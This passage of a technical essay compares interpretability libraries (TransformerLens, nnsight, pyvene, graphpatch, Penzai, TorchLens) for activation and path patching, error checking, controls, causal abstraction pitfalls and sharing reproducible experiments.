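| Threshold edit | Yes | Yes, as arithmetic or in a conditional context | Yes | Needs a custom function or class |
| Selected steps | Needs a counter | Needs a step number on each read and write | Yes, with `tracer.iter` | Needs a custom class with a counter, or a choice made in the call |
| Path patching | Yes, over several runs | Yes, over several runs | Yes, over several runs | Yes for the effect on the final output; otherwise needs a second call |
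| Inside attention | Needs a hook point in the model's code | Needs a module that takes or returns the value | Yes, with `.source` | Needs a module that takes or returns the value |
| Training loop | Yes, with the loop outside the function | Needs an iterator context | Yes | Holds the trainable part; the loop and the loss stay in code |

Some of these gaps are just missing features. nnsight users can write `tracer.iter[[0, 2, 4]]` to act at three steps of generation, and a configuration could have a similar field. Users would still have to count steps carefully. NDIF's guide describes `tracer.iter[1:3]` as steps 1 and 2 in one place and as steps 1 to 3 in another. The first description is correct because Python slices exclude the end index.

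The attention row depends partly on how the model's programmers arranged their code. Wu reads GPT-2's attention weights with pyvene at `h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input`, which works because the model passes the weights through a dropout module. Many models now use a fused routine that computes attention in one call. None of the four designs, including nnsight with `.source`, can access the weights inside that call unless the user switches to a slower routine.

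The threshold and path patching rows are more instructive, because there the difficulty comes from the designs themselves.

### An edit with a condition

Suppose again that the toy network, with *h* = 2*x* and *y* = 3*h* + *x*, should have *h* set to zero whenever it exceeds 5. A recorder can't use Python's `if` for this, which is why nnsight added a conditional context. But this particular edit doesn't need a branch:

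new *h* = *h* × (*h* ≤ 5)

The comparison counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. For *x* = 1, the new *h* is 2 × 1 = 2 and the output is 7. For *x* = 4, the new *h* is 8 × 0 = 0 and the output is 4. Both operations are ordinary nodes, and the graph is the same for every input.

A graph needs a branch when a condition decides which computation runs, such as whether to skip ten blocks or run the model again. PyTorch's operator for this is `torch.cond`, which it labels a prototype and which doesn't allow a branch to change its inputs in place. The usual ablation, `out[:] = 0`, would have to become an expression that returns a new tensor.

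In pyvene, the user can write the threshold as a custom class:

```python
class ZeroIfLarge(pv.ConstantSourceIntervention):
    def forward(self, base, source=None, subspaces=None):
        large = base.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True) > 50
        return torch.where(large, torch.zeros_like(base), base)

config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 5, "component": "mlp_output",
    "intervention_type": ZeroIfLarge})
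```

`torch.where` chooses between two tensors, here zeros and the original activation. The configuration still specifies the layer and the component, but the threshold of 50 is now in the class, so a program that reads only the configuration won't find it.

The class also receives only the activation at its own location. If the condition depends on block 3 and the edit applies to block 8, one function has to store the result in a variable outside both functions so the other can read it. TransformerLens hooks have the same limitation. In an nnsight trace, the two steps can share an ordinary variable within the same section of code.

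A condition can also be written as data. The interpretability company Goodfire documents an interface built on features, patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. Users compare a feature with a number or another feature, then pass the comparison and the edit to a function called `set_when`. One example strengthens a "talk like a pirate" feature when the model talks about whales and penguins. A pyvene configuration could have a similar field, perhaps `"when": {"measure": "norm", "above": 50}`. The format would need extending to measure similarity to a vector or to join two conditions with "or". Each addition would make it more like a programming language, without Python's debugger or documentation.

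### One route through the model

To show path patching, we add a second route from *h* to the output of the toy network. Let *g* = 5*h* and *y* = 3*h* + *g* + *x*, so *h* affects *y* both directly and through *g*.

| Run | *h* | *g* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 1 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Source, *x* = 4 | 8 | 40 | 68 |
| Base, *h* patched | 8 | 40 | 65 |
| Base, *h* patched, *g* held at its base value | 8 | 10 | 35 |
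| Base, only *g* patched | 2 | 40 | 47 |

Ordinary patching raises the output by 48. The direct route accounts for 18 of this and the route through *g* for 30. The two effects add up exactly because this network, unlike a transformer, is linear.

The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* points to two papers on the method. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths in a computation graph. Wang and colleagues choose a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers further on. They then take these steps:

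1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, saving the activations of the heads in both.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's activation taken from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value.
3. Save the values that the receivers would have in that run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, patch the saved values into the receivers, and measure the logit difference.

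Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through one of them. The MLPs are not frozen, so the change can still reach a receiver through an MLP.

Wu's pyvene tutorial builds its path patching configuration with a Python loop. For a head in block 4 of GPT-2 small, the loop produces sixteen entries. One patches the head, and the other fifteen freeze block 4's MLP and the attention and MLP layers of blocks 5 to 11. This differs from the experiment in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which does not freeze the MLPs. If *g* in the toy network were an MLP, that paper's method would give 65 for the route from *h* to the output, and Wu's would give 35.

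A program can easily find this difference by reading the sixteen entries. Finding it in a hook script would be harder, because the freezing might be spread over several functions. But the entries leave out two things the experiment depends on.

The configuration does not specify which entries are freezes. All sixteen entries use the same operation, which replaces the activation with one from a source prompt. Fifteen of them are freezes only if the call passes the base prompt again as their source. In a second version of the example, which trains the intervention, Wu does this with a variable named `restore_source`. If that variable held any other sentence, the configuration would be the same, but the experiment would no longer be path patching.

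The saved configuration also omits the rule behind the list, "freeze everything after the sender". That rule is in the loop, and the configuration has only its result for a model with twelve blocks. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the loop would produce 88 entries.

The configuration also measures only the direct effect on the end of the residual stream. To use a particular head as the receiver, the user would need one call to collect the head's new value, a second to patch it in, and Python code to pass the value between them.

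In principle, nnsight's graph suits path patching best, because a setter, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define it, leads to a single operation. In the toy network, one setter could send the source value of *h* to the final sum while *g* still receives the old one. Transformers seldom have such an edge, because each head adds its output to the residual stream and all later layers take the total as input. nnsight users therefore end up freezing components too.

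### Code in configurations, data in code

The custom class above put code back into a configuration. A more troublesome example in Wu's tutorial is a class that multiplies an activation by a chosen number. Wu runs it with 0, 0.7 and 1 to study gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. The class defines its printed form as `MultiplierIntervention()`, which omits the number, so a complete ablation (0) looks the same as an edit that changes nothing (1).

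Experiments written as code also contain data, such as the hook name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in a TransformerLens script or the module path `model.transformer.h[5]` in an nnsight trace. A forum post by David Bau, whose team builds nnsight, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, has a good example of keeping such data together. A dictionary lists the neurons to change by layer, so the entry for layer 13 holds the numbers 9469 and 7737. A short loop then sets each neuron to 5 in Llama 2. Bau describes the experiment as forcing on eight neurons, but the dictionary has ten: three each in layers 12 and 14, two in layer 13, and one each in layers 15 and 16. Readers can easily check the count because the locations are all in one place.

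Every design contains both data and code, but they differ in which parts of an experiment are data. In TransformerLens, the hook point is data, and the token position and operation are code. In pyvene, the layer, the component and the name of the operation are data, and what a custom operation does is code. nnsight's graph expressed the most as data, with a node for each operation, though even an "add" node relied on PyTorch's code for addition. nnsight now captures everything as code.

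### Three other places to draw the line

#### graphpatch

graphpatch turns the model itself into a graph. The user wraps a PyTorch model together with an example input, and the library uses `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, to extract the operations inside each module. Each operation becomes a node with a name. For example, `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3` is the result of a multiplication inside the MLP of the eighteenth block. The user then gives a dictionary that pairs node names with patches, which may record a value, set it to zero or add something to it. If a node has several patches, graphpatch applies them in order.

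This makes the edit inside attention like any other edit, as long as the attention code compiles into separate operations. It also helps with training, because the vector a patch adds can be a trainable parameter. According to *graphpatch a python library for activation patching*, Evan Lloyd wrote the library because TransformerLens's hook points are hard to maintain and need new work for each model.

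But the compiler can't handle all Python code. According to graphpatch's *Notes on compilation*, a module that fails to compile keeps only its inputs, outputs, parameters and buffers as places to patch. By default the user gets no warning, but an option turns such failures into errors.

graphpatch does better than plain hooks when a model calls the same module twice. It gives each call its own node, so the user can patch `linear_0` and leave `linear_1` alone. Its comparison with other libraries is out of date, though. It describes nnsight as limited to module inputs and outputs, and TorchLens as unable to patch.

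#### Penzai

Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, starts from the model too, but makes it a data structure that the user edits. Penzai is a library for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. A Penzai model is a tree of small layers, and its structure matches the computation one for one. Even the softmax, the step that produces the attention weights, is an object in the tree. To intervene on the weights, the user selects that object and inserts a new layer after it:

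```python
edited = (pz.select(model)
          .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
          .insert_after(new_layer))
```

The result is a changed copy, so the original model has no leftover hooks. Printing the copy shows the intervention and its location, and the printed text is enough to rebuild the edited architecture. As written, the selection covers every softmax in the model, but users can also select by position.

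Penzai also allows edits that are awkward with hooks. One of Johnson's examples replaces a block's feed-forward layer (MLP) with a linear approximation and adds a layer that copies activations between runs in the same batch. These edits change how the model computes, whereas a hook would only change a value it has computed.

The user may still have to write `new_layer` in code. A threshold edit would probably take the arithmetic form, since Penzai's models avoid branches at run time. A bigger drawback is that someone first has to rebuild each type of model from Penzai's layers. Johnson lists Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia as supported. Johnson also criticises hook and tracing libraries because users must locate an activation before they can change it, each time with a different syntax. Penzai users have to locate it too, though the printed tree makes this easier.

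#### TorchLens

TorchLens records every operation and its result during a run of an ordinary PyTorch model. The user searches the record for places to intervene, makes a copy of it called a fork, attaches changes to the fork, and replays it. Users can search by operation type, module or label, and combine these with "and" and "or". TorchLens includes ready-made changes such as ablation, steering, noise and clamping.

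A replay repeats the recorded operations, which works if the edit wouldn't have changed which operations run. Suppose the original toy network, without *g*, had one more line that doubled *y* whenever *h* was above 5. Recording it with *x* = 4 gives *h* = 8 and *y* = 56. If the user then sets *h* to zero, the replay computes 3 × 0 + 4 = 4 and doubles it to 8. The real network would skip the doubling and return 4. For such cases, TorchLens has a `rerun` command that runs the model again with the changes attached.

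Few language models branch on their activations in this way, but generation is similar because changing a token changes all the later steps. TorchLens also can't record models compiled with `torch.compile`, which graphpatch depends on.

### The case for declarative form

Wu and colleagues present pyvene's configuration format as intuitive, extensible, and useful for sharing intervened models. These claims reflect a more general argument for writing experiments as data, which has several premises.

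The argument for using a graph or configuration is that most interventions apply one of a few operations at a named location, so a small vocabulary should cover them. The similarity between TorchLens's ready-made edits and pyvene's built-in types supports this. The objection is that a vocabulary describes experiments people have already done, while researchers often want to run ones it doesn't include. Four of the five cases above needed something beyond pyvene's standard settings.

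The argument also assumes that a program can determine what an experiment does from the data alone. This is mostly true for the location of an intervention, which is an advantage over a hook function. But the data only names the operation, and the library's code may not do what the name suggests. Size can also be a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of a head and one in a later block. Path patching between all of them would take thousands of entries as data, but the loop that generates them takes a few lines and shows the intention better.

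Restricting users to known settings is also supposed to prevent obscure configurations, but pyvene has to accept user-supplied functions because many experiments would be impossible without them. Readers of a configuration that includes such functions have to understand both the settings and the Python. The nnsight team considered an interface like Penzai's but chose context managers, the `with` blocks in which users write their interventions. Bau says that context managers are easier to use and let people write complex changes readably in ordinary PyTorch, and that the team wanted remote execution to be part of the core.

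The first two points are Bau's judgement as someone who builds the library, supported by an example but no comparison of users. They are plausible for researchers who already know PyTorch. The third is about what people should have to write, not what a library should save, so it doesn't count against storing experiments as data. When Bau wrote the post, users wrote code, and nnsight turned the contents of the `with` block into a graph, a form of data, which it sent to the server.

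The last premise is that data is easier to save and load than code. Wu says the configuration file "tells everything about your configuration", which is true, but it leaves out the prompts and token positions. Source code is text, so it can be saved too. Data has the advantage here only if it includes more of the experiment than pyvene's configurations usually do.

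## Which mistakes can each design catch?

All four designs catch many of the mistakes that make an experiment impossible to run. None reliably catches a mistake that turns it into a different experiment that also runs, such as an edit at the wrong word. A researcher therefore has three questions to answer about any intervention:

- Is the experiment well formed? The location must exist, the shapes must fit, and each value must be available when the code needs it.
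- Does it make the intended edit? The right values should change by the right amount, and nothing else should.
- Does the result support the conclusion?

TransformerLens tests the first two questions separately. The tests described in *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure* check whether hooks exist, fire and give compatible shapes, without comparing any values. Those in *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration* compare activations with those of a reference model, with a default tolerance of 0.02. A hook point that supplied the wrong activation in the right shape could pass the structural tests but should fail the comparison.

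### Six mistakes

"Before" and "during" refer to the model's run.

| Mistake | TransformerLens | nnsight, recorded graph | nnsight, captured code | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt location | Before, for an exact name in HookedTransformer; not at all for a filter | Before, while recording | When the code reaches the line | Before, when wrapping the model |
| Tensor of the wrong shape | During, if an operation fails | Before, with validation; otherwise during | Before, with a scan; otherwise during | During, if an operation fails |
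| Value read too late | During, if the variable doesn't exist yet | Forbidden by the paper's rule | During, with an `OutOfOrderError` | Doesn't arise between runs |
| Leftover hook or edit | Not caught | Not caught, but rarer | Not caught, but rarer | No check described |
| Wrong token | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| "Before" value overwritten | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | No check described; separate calls avoid it |

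HookedTransformer catches a misspelt location when the user gives an exact name, because it looks the name up in a dictionary of the model's modules and raises a `KeyError` if it isn't there. It's unclear whether TransformerBridge also catches the mistake. Its `get_hook_point` method can return `None`, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, and *The Hook System* doesn't specify what `run_with_hooks` does with an unknown name. If a user misspells a filter instead, for example by asking for names ending in `hook_resid_pots`, no name matches, so TransformerLens attaches nothing and the model runs unchanged. The measured effect is then zero, which the user could mistake for a real result.

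In nnsight, a location is a chain of Python attributes, and a misspelt attribute raises an `AttributeError`. The graph version raised this error while recording. With captured code, the error comes when the worker reaches the line, which may be after several blocks have run. pyvene looks up the module when the user creates the `IntervenableModel`, so a component it can't find stops the script at that point.

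**Wrong shape.** TransformerLens hook functions are supposed to return a tensor of the same shape as the one they received, but PyTorch puts whatever they return into the model. If `set_to_8` in the toy network returned `torch.tensor([8.0, 8.0])`, the network would output 25 twice for its single input. Larger models usually stop with an error because a later operation can't combine the shapes, but if the mismatched axis has length one, PyTorch may stretch it to fit and raise no error.

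An intervention may need a value that the model hasn't computed yet. In TransformerLens, this happens when a hook at block 2 needs a value that another hook saves at block 5. In a fresh session, Python raises a `NameError`. If an earlier experiment in the same notebook set the variable, the hook uses that old value and the run finishes without an error.

In a recorded graph, an edit at block 2 that needed block 5's output would break the rule against cycles. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state this rule but don't describe a check for it. With captured code, the `OutOfOrderError` message includes the name of the value that the worker missed. According to NDIF's guide, the suffix `.i0` in such a message means the module's first call, which helps identify the call when a model generates several tokens. In pyvene, the source run finishes before the base run needs its activations, so the user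 can't put these steps in the wrong order.

**Leftover hook.** TransformerLens doesn't stop a run that has a leftover hook. nnsight removes its hooks after each trace, but `model.edit(inplace=True)` changes every later trace until the user calls `model.clear_edits()`. Without `inplace=True`, the edits apply only to a separate version of the model. Wrapping one PyTorch model twice in nnsight is also safe because the second wrapper replaces the first one's hooks. Wu and colleagues don't describe any check in pyvene for hooks that other code has left on the model.

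In both TransformerLens hooks and nnsight traces, an in-place edit can overwrite a saved "before" value. If a hook in the toy network stores *h* as `before` and then zeroes *h* in place, `before` becomes 0 too. Similarly, nnsight requires the user to call `tracer.cache()` before making any edits, yet the cache ends up with the edited values. In pyvene, the user can collect the original activation in a call that makes no edit.

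### Checking shapes with fake tensors

nnsight can move some of these errors to before the run. It uses PyTorch's fake tensors, which have a shape, a data type and a device but no values. PyTorch knows how each operation changes a shape. Multiplying a 5 × 768 tensor by a 768 × 3,072 one gives 5 × 3,072, for example, and PyTorch can work this out without multiplying any numbers. A whole forward pass with fake tensors is therefore cheap, and it doesn't need the model's real weights.

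In the graph version of nnsight, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separated scanning from validation. Scanning ran the model once on fake tensors and stored a fake input and output for every module. Validation then applied each of the user's operations to those fake values as nnsight recorded the operation, so a bad operation raised an error at the line where the user wrote it. In the version that captures code, the user puts the intervention in a `model.scan` block.

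Suppose a researcher has computed a steering vector on GPT-2 medium, whose residual stream has 1,024 numbers per token, and tries to add it to GPT-2 small, which has 768:

```python
v = torch.randn(1024)

with model.scan("The capital of Spain is"):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] += v
```

The prompt has five tokens, so the shapes are:

```
block 5's output     (1, 5, 768)
its last token       (1, 768)
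v                    (1024)
```

PyTorch compares tensor shapes from right to left, and each pair of lengths must either be equal or include a 1. Here the lengths are 768 and 1,024, so the addition fails before nnsight has run the real model. Catching the error this early saves little time on a small model, but it saves more when the experiment would have waited in a queue for a model with 70 billion parameters.

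A scan should also catch a misspelt module name or a read in the wrong order, because the same code runs alongside the fake pass. It can't evaluate a condition on an activation's value, and it accepts any shape that PyTorch can broadcast. If `v` were mistakenly a single number, PyTorch would add it to all 768 dimensions and the scan would pass.

Even when a scan fails, the user has to work out why. NDIF's guide gives this line as an example of validation, for a scan of the prompt "Hello":

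```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:, 10] = 0  # Will fail if dim < 11
```

In the versions where a block returned a tuple, `output[0]` had the axes batch, position and dimension, so `[:, 10]` selected a token position. The line would fail on "Hello", which has fewer than eleven tokens, even though the comment suggests that it needs at least eleven dimensions and GPT-2 has 768. With a prompt of eleven tokens or more, the line would run without an error and zero every dimension at the eleventh token.

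### A wrong edit with the right shape

The same sentence about Spain shows how a wrong edit can pass every shape check. GPT-2's tokenizer gives " Spain" index 3, the index that pyvene's paper labels as the third token. TransformerLens's default start-of-text token moves every word along by one:

| Index | Without the start-of-text token | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The" | start of text |
| 1 | " capital" | "The" |
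| 2 | " of" | " capital" |
| 3 | " Spain" | " of" |
| 4 | " is" | " Spain" |
| 5 | | " is" |

A researcher who copies index 3 from a pyvene script into a TransformerLens script will patch " of" instead of the country's token. Both activations have 768 numbers, so the code runs and gives a plausible logit difference. The difference may well be small, and the researcher might conclude that the country's token doesn't matter at this depth.

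TransformerLens's documentation says that the start-of-text setting is the usual cause of positions that are off by one. Its `get_token_position` method lets the user name the token instead:

```python
position = model.get_token_position(" Spain", prompt)     # 4
```

The method raises an error if the prompt doesn't contain the token. It would probably reject "Spain" without the space, because the tokenizer treats that as different text. It can still return the wrong position if the token occurs twice, because it returns the first occurrence unless the user asks for the last. The position is also one too high if the user turns off the start-of-text token for the run but not for this call.

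In any of the libraries, the script can check the word at the chosen index:

```python
assert tokenizer.decode(ids[position]) == " Spain"
```

Here `ids` must be the token IDs that the model runs on, including any start-of-text token. The check works because the script now records the intended location twice, as a number and as a word.

### Controls for the edit

Researchers can test whether an experiment makes the intended edit by running it in cases where they already know what the result should be. The simplest control is to patch a run with its own activations, which should leave the output unchanged. In the toy network with *x* = 1, the patch replaces 2 with 2 and the output stays at 7. In the running example, the researcher uses "The Colosseum is in" as both source and base, and compares the logit difference with that of an unpatched run. The rescaled effect can't be used here because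 the source and base outputs are the same, which would make it 0 divided by 0.

On one machine, with the same software and batch, the two results should match exactly or almost exactly. A larger gap can be harmless if the unpatched run used different attention code. TransformerLens uses a plain attention routine so that hooks can reach the attention weights. Its source code lists the difference from the Transformers library's default routine as about 0.001. Running both halves of the control in the same library avoids the question of whether a gap of that size matters.

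Self-patching is good at finding a mismatch between where the code reads and where it writes. The nnsight paper's example copies token 5 of the Colosseum sentence to token 6 of the Louvre sentence, although the two subjects should end at the same index. With the Louvre sentence in both rows, the same line would copy token 5's vector over token 6's, and the output would almost certainly change. A script that found the end of the subject in each row would copy the vector onto itself.

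But an experiment that does nothing also passes this control. The misspelt filter would pass, and so would an edit that reads and writes the same wrong token. Researchers therefore also need a control that must have an effect. For example, they can use two prompts with the same number of tokens and replace the residual stream at every position with the source run's. This should reproduce the source run's output, giving a rescaled effect of 1.

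A third control compares the activation before and after the edit. In this nnsight code, `v` is a steering vector of the right length, with no zeros in it:

```python
block = model.transformer.h[5]

with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
    before = block.output.clone().save()
    block.output[:, 3] += v
    after = block.output.save()

(before != after).any(dim=-1)    # [[False, False, False, True, False]]
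```

Only the position at index 3 has changed. If the user had left out the index, all five values would be true.

| Control | Expected result | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | Same output | Reading one token and writing another |
| Replace the residual stream at every position | The source run's output | A hook that never fires |
| Compare the activation before and after | Only the chosen position differs | A missing index |
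| Steer with a strength of zero | Same output | Code that changes something besides adding the vector |
| Rerun the base prompt with no interventions | The output saved from a fresh session | A leftover hook |

All five would still pass if the researcher meant block 5 and wrote 6 throughout.

### Stating a hypothesis that an intervention can test

Researchers can make exactly the edit they intended and still learn little about how the model works. To test an explanation, they need to state what it predicts for each intervention. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing are two ways to do this.

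Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the sum at some location, and then adds *c*. Under causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, this hypothesis consists of an algorithm with named variables, here *S* = *a* + *b* and output = *S* + *c*, and a map from those variables to parts of the network. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs agree.

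Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, taking *S* from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should therefore output 12 when the researcher patches the matching location. Other explanations predict other numbers:

| What the network uses the location for | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| The sum *a* + *b* | 12 |
| Only *b* | 9 |
| The whole answer | 15 |
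| Nothing | 6 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. The choice of pairs matters. With 1, 5, 6 as the source, "the sum" and "only *b*" both predict 9, so even a thousand pairs like that one would not distinguish between them.

Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), uses swaps that should not change the output. The researcher also states a hypothesis as a simplified graph with a map to the network, then replaces each activation with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For the base input 1, 2, 3, the location hypothesized to hold *a* + *b* could take its value from the input 0, 3, 8, because *a* + *b* is 3 in both. Any part of the network that is irrelevant under the hypothesis takes its value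 from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. The researcher measures how much of the model's performance remains over a whole dataset.

Scrubbing catches mistakes largely because of its random replacements. Suppose the location holds only *b*, and *a* reaches the output by another route. That route is irrelevant under the hypothesis, so scrubbing might fill it with *a* = 7 from a random input. The location supplies *b* = 3, and the output is 7 + 3 + 3 = 13. Without the random replacement, *a* would still be 1 and the output would be 7, a much smaller error.

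Each library can carry out the swaps, but the specifications described so far don't include the hypothesis. In pyvene's example of distributed alignment search (DAS), the configuration specifies the layer and the type of swap. The prediction that GPT-2 should answer " Rome" is given as a label in the code that follows the call. Someone reading only the configuration could not tell what result would count against the explanation.

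### A correct experiment with a wrong conclusion

DAS, which learns the direction to patch, also shows how a flawless specification can support a false claim. Take a network that copies its input *x* straight to the output. It also has an activation with two numbers, (*p*, *q*). The first is always equal to *x*, but the network never uses it. The second affects the output, but on every ordinary input it is 0:

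*p* = *x*,  *q* = 0,  *y* = *x* + 2*q*

A researcher uses DAS to look for a direction in (*p*, *q*) that controls the output, and finds (1, 1)/√2. For a base of *x* = 1 and a source of *x* = 4, the patch adds (1.5, 1.5) to the activation:

| Run | (*p*, *q*) | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Source, *x* = 4 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Base, direction patched | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 |
| Base, whole activation patched | (4, 0) | 1 |
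| Base, whole activation set to zero | (0, 0) | 1 |

The patched run gives the source's answer, and it would do so for any pair of inputs, including pairs held out of training, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The tensor shapes match, the edit is the intended one, and patching a run with its own activations changes nothing. The researcher concludes that the network stores *x* along this direction and uses it to produce the answer.

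That is false, because in ordinary runs this activation contributes nothing. The patch reads *x* from *p*, which the network ignores, and writes part of it into *q*, which is normally inactive. The last two rows of the table reveal the problem, since neither replacing nor removing the whole activation has any effect. The patched value of *q*, 1.5, is another clue, because it never occurs in an ordinary run.

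Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and reported examples in real language models. In a 2024 reply, Wu and several other pyvene authors argued that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations most people would accept, and that its practical examples came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the interventions. The toy network shows that high accuracy on new pairs isn't enough to rule out the problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

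Causal abstraction has a broader problem when researchers allow more complicated maps between algorithm and network than the straight directions DAS looks for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, where the task was to work out which of two people received an object. Those models can't do the task, so the score must have come from the map. Researchers who base a claim on a learned map should therefore report what kinds of map the search allowed and what score the same search reaches on an untrained copy of the model.

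## What must be shared for someone else to rerun an experiment?

Anyone who wants to check a result, or repeat a search on an untrained copy of the model, first has to rerun the original experiment. How easily they can do so depends on what the author gives them. A TransformerLens user can share a notebook, and a pyvene user can upload a saved model to Hugging Face. nnsight used to turn an experiment into a JSON graph, and now it packs up the code. This table compares the four against the list of what a specification must fix:

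| Item | Notebook with hooks | nnsight's JSON graph | nnsight's packed code | Saved pyvene model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name; revision if the author gives one | Name only | Name; revision if the author gives one | No; the user supplies it |
| Inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Location | Yes, in code | Yes, as data | Yes, in code | Layer and component, but not token or dimensions |
| Operation | Yes, in code | Yes, one node per step | Yes, in code | Name of a class |
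| Replacement values | Recomputed on each run | Yes | Yes | Only if constant and in the configuration |
| Order | Yes, if the cells run in order | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Metric | Yes | Only if inside the trace | Only if inside the trace | No |
| Software versions | Only if the author adds them | No | Checked separately | Partly |

A notebook stores each cell's output beside the code, so a colleague can see what number they should get, but that output can be out of date. If the author changes the source prompt and reruns only that cell, the file will show the new prompt with the old logit difference. Jupyter, the usual notebook software, numbers cells in the order they ran, so a jump in the numbers suggests that some output may be out of date. Authors can avoid the problem by restarting the notebook and running every cell before they share it.

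The JSON graph was easier to compare and archive. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that researchers could keep it under version control, where a change from block 5 to block 6 would show up as a changed line. But to run one today, a colleague would probably have to install a version of nnsight from before 0.5, when the library switched to capturing code.

### How nnsight packs up code

To run a trace on NDIF, nnsight has to send the code to a server. It used to send bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python compiles a program into before running it. These instructions differ between Python versions. For example, Python 3.10 compiles the addition in `h + 0.5` to `BINARY_ADD`, which Python 3.11 replaced with `BINARY_OP`. A server running one version may therefore fail to run bytecode from the other, even though the line of Python means the same in both.

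Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed nnsight in a pull request for version 0.5.16 so that it sends source text, which the server compiles with its own version of Python. According to an automated review of the pull request, the reason was compatibility between Python versions. Code that uses newer syntax will still fail on a server running an older version.

A remote run now goes like this:

1. nnsight packs the source text together with the objects it uses, then compresses the result. These objects have to include outside variables such as a steering vector, because the server has no other way to get them.
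2. It sends the package to NDIF and receives status updates while the job waits and runs.
3. The server unpacks the code and runs it with a model that is already in memory.
4. nnsight downloads the values the user saved.

The packing uses cloudpickle, a Python library that turns functions and other objects into bytes. If a function belongs to a module that Python can import, cloudpickle normally packs only a reference to it, so the other machine must be able to import the same module. If the helper `ablate_large_mlps` is in `helpers.py` on the author's laptop and the server doesn't have that file, the job fails with a `ModuleNotFoundError`.

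To prevent this, the author can pass the module to nnsight's `register` function, which makes cloudpickle pack the functions themselves. This should also work for an installed package that the server lacks, if the package is written entirely in Python. The cloudpickle documentation calls the underlying feature experimental. Registering the module also helps with record-keeping, because the pickled data contains the helper as it was when the author sent it, even if they edit the file later.

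Packages that the server already has, such as Transformers, still go by reference, so the job uses the server's version. A different version can change what the same code does, as the `block.output[0]` example showed. nnsight's `compare` function displays a table of the local and remote versions of Python and its packages, and highlights differences in important ones such as nnsight, Transformers and PyTorch. Authors who want colleagues to know the versions should save that table with the results.

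#### Putting the whole experiment in one request

A trace contains only one forward pass, but a session can combine several. Here is the running example as a session, with `block`, `paris` and `rome` defined as before:

```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        saved = block.output[:, -1]

    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
        block.output[:, -1] = saved
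        logits = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
        difference = (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).save()
```

The request now contains both prompts, both locations, the operation and the metric, but it still lacks an unpatched run for comparison. NDIF's guide includes such a run in its example. The first trace reads an activation from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe, the second runs a sentence about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal unchanged, and the third patches that activation into the O'Neal sentence.

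The server returns only saved values. If the code appends results to a list that the author created before the trace, the server fills its own copy and the author's list stays empty. A job can also run a function on the author's computer partway through. If that function reads a local file, a colleague will need the file too.

nnsight's packing functions can write to a file, so an author could send a colleague the packed code directly. The plain script is usually better, because the colleague can read it before running it. The packed file is more useful as a supplement, since it fixes the helper functions and the exact numbers in the steering vector.

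### What pyvene saves

pyvene's `save` method writes a directory containing the configuration and, where an intervention has values to store, a separate binary file. With `save_to_hf_hub=True`, it also uploads the result to Hugging Face.

Wu and colleagues end the first example in their paper with such an upload. The example zeroes dimensions 10 to 12 of an MLP's output at one token of "The capital of Spain is". The configuration gives the operation as `VanillaIntervention`, and the call supplies the zeros, the token position, the three dimensions and the prompt. Someone who downloaded the saved model would learn that something replaces the output of the MLP in block 0, but not that the experiment was an ablation. Using `ZeroIntervention` would at least have recorded the operation.

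To load a saved experiment, the colleague has to supply the model:

```python
patcher = pv.IntervenableModel.load("./tmp/", model=gpt2)
```

The weights of GPT-2 aren't in the directory, which keeps it small. The author therefore has to give the model's name and revision separately.

Wu's tutorial saves several unrelated experiments to the same `./tmp/` directory, and pyvene only gives a notice that the directory exists. Authors should use a new directory for each experiment so that they don't share a configuration along with binary files left over from an earlier experiment.

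#### Custom classes

Custom interventions are harder to share. The saved format records a class's name and import path but not its code, so loading a class that the user wrote may fail for someone who doesn't have that code. The tutorial doesn't cover this case.

A colleague would need the Python file to rebuild `ZeroIfLarge`, the earlier class that zeroes an activation when its norm is above 50, because its name alone isn't enough. If they already had a class of the same name with a threshold of 60, the configuration wouldn't show the difference. The safest course is to put custom classes in a module, share it along with the saved directory, and record which version the experiment used.

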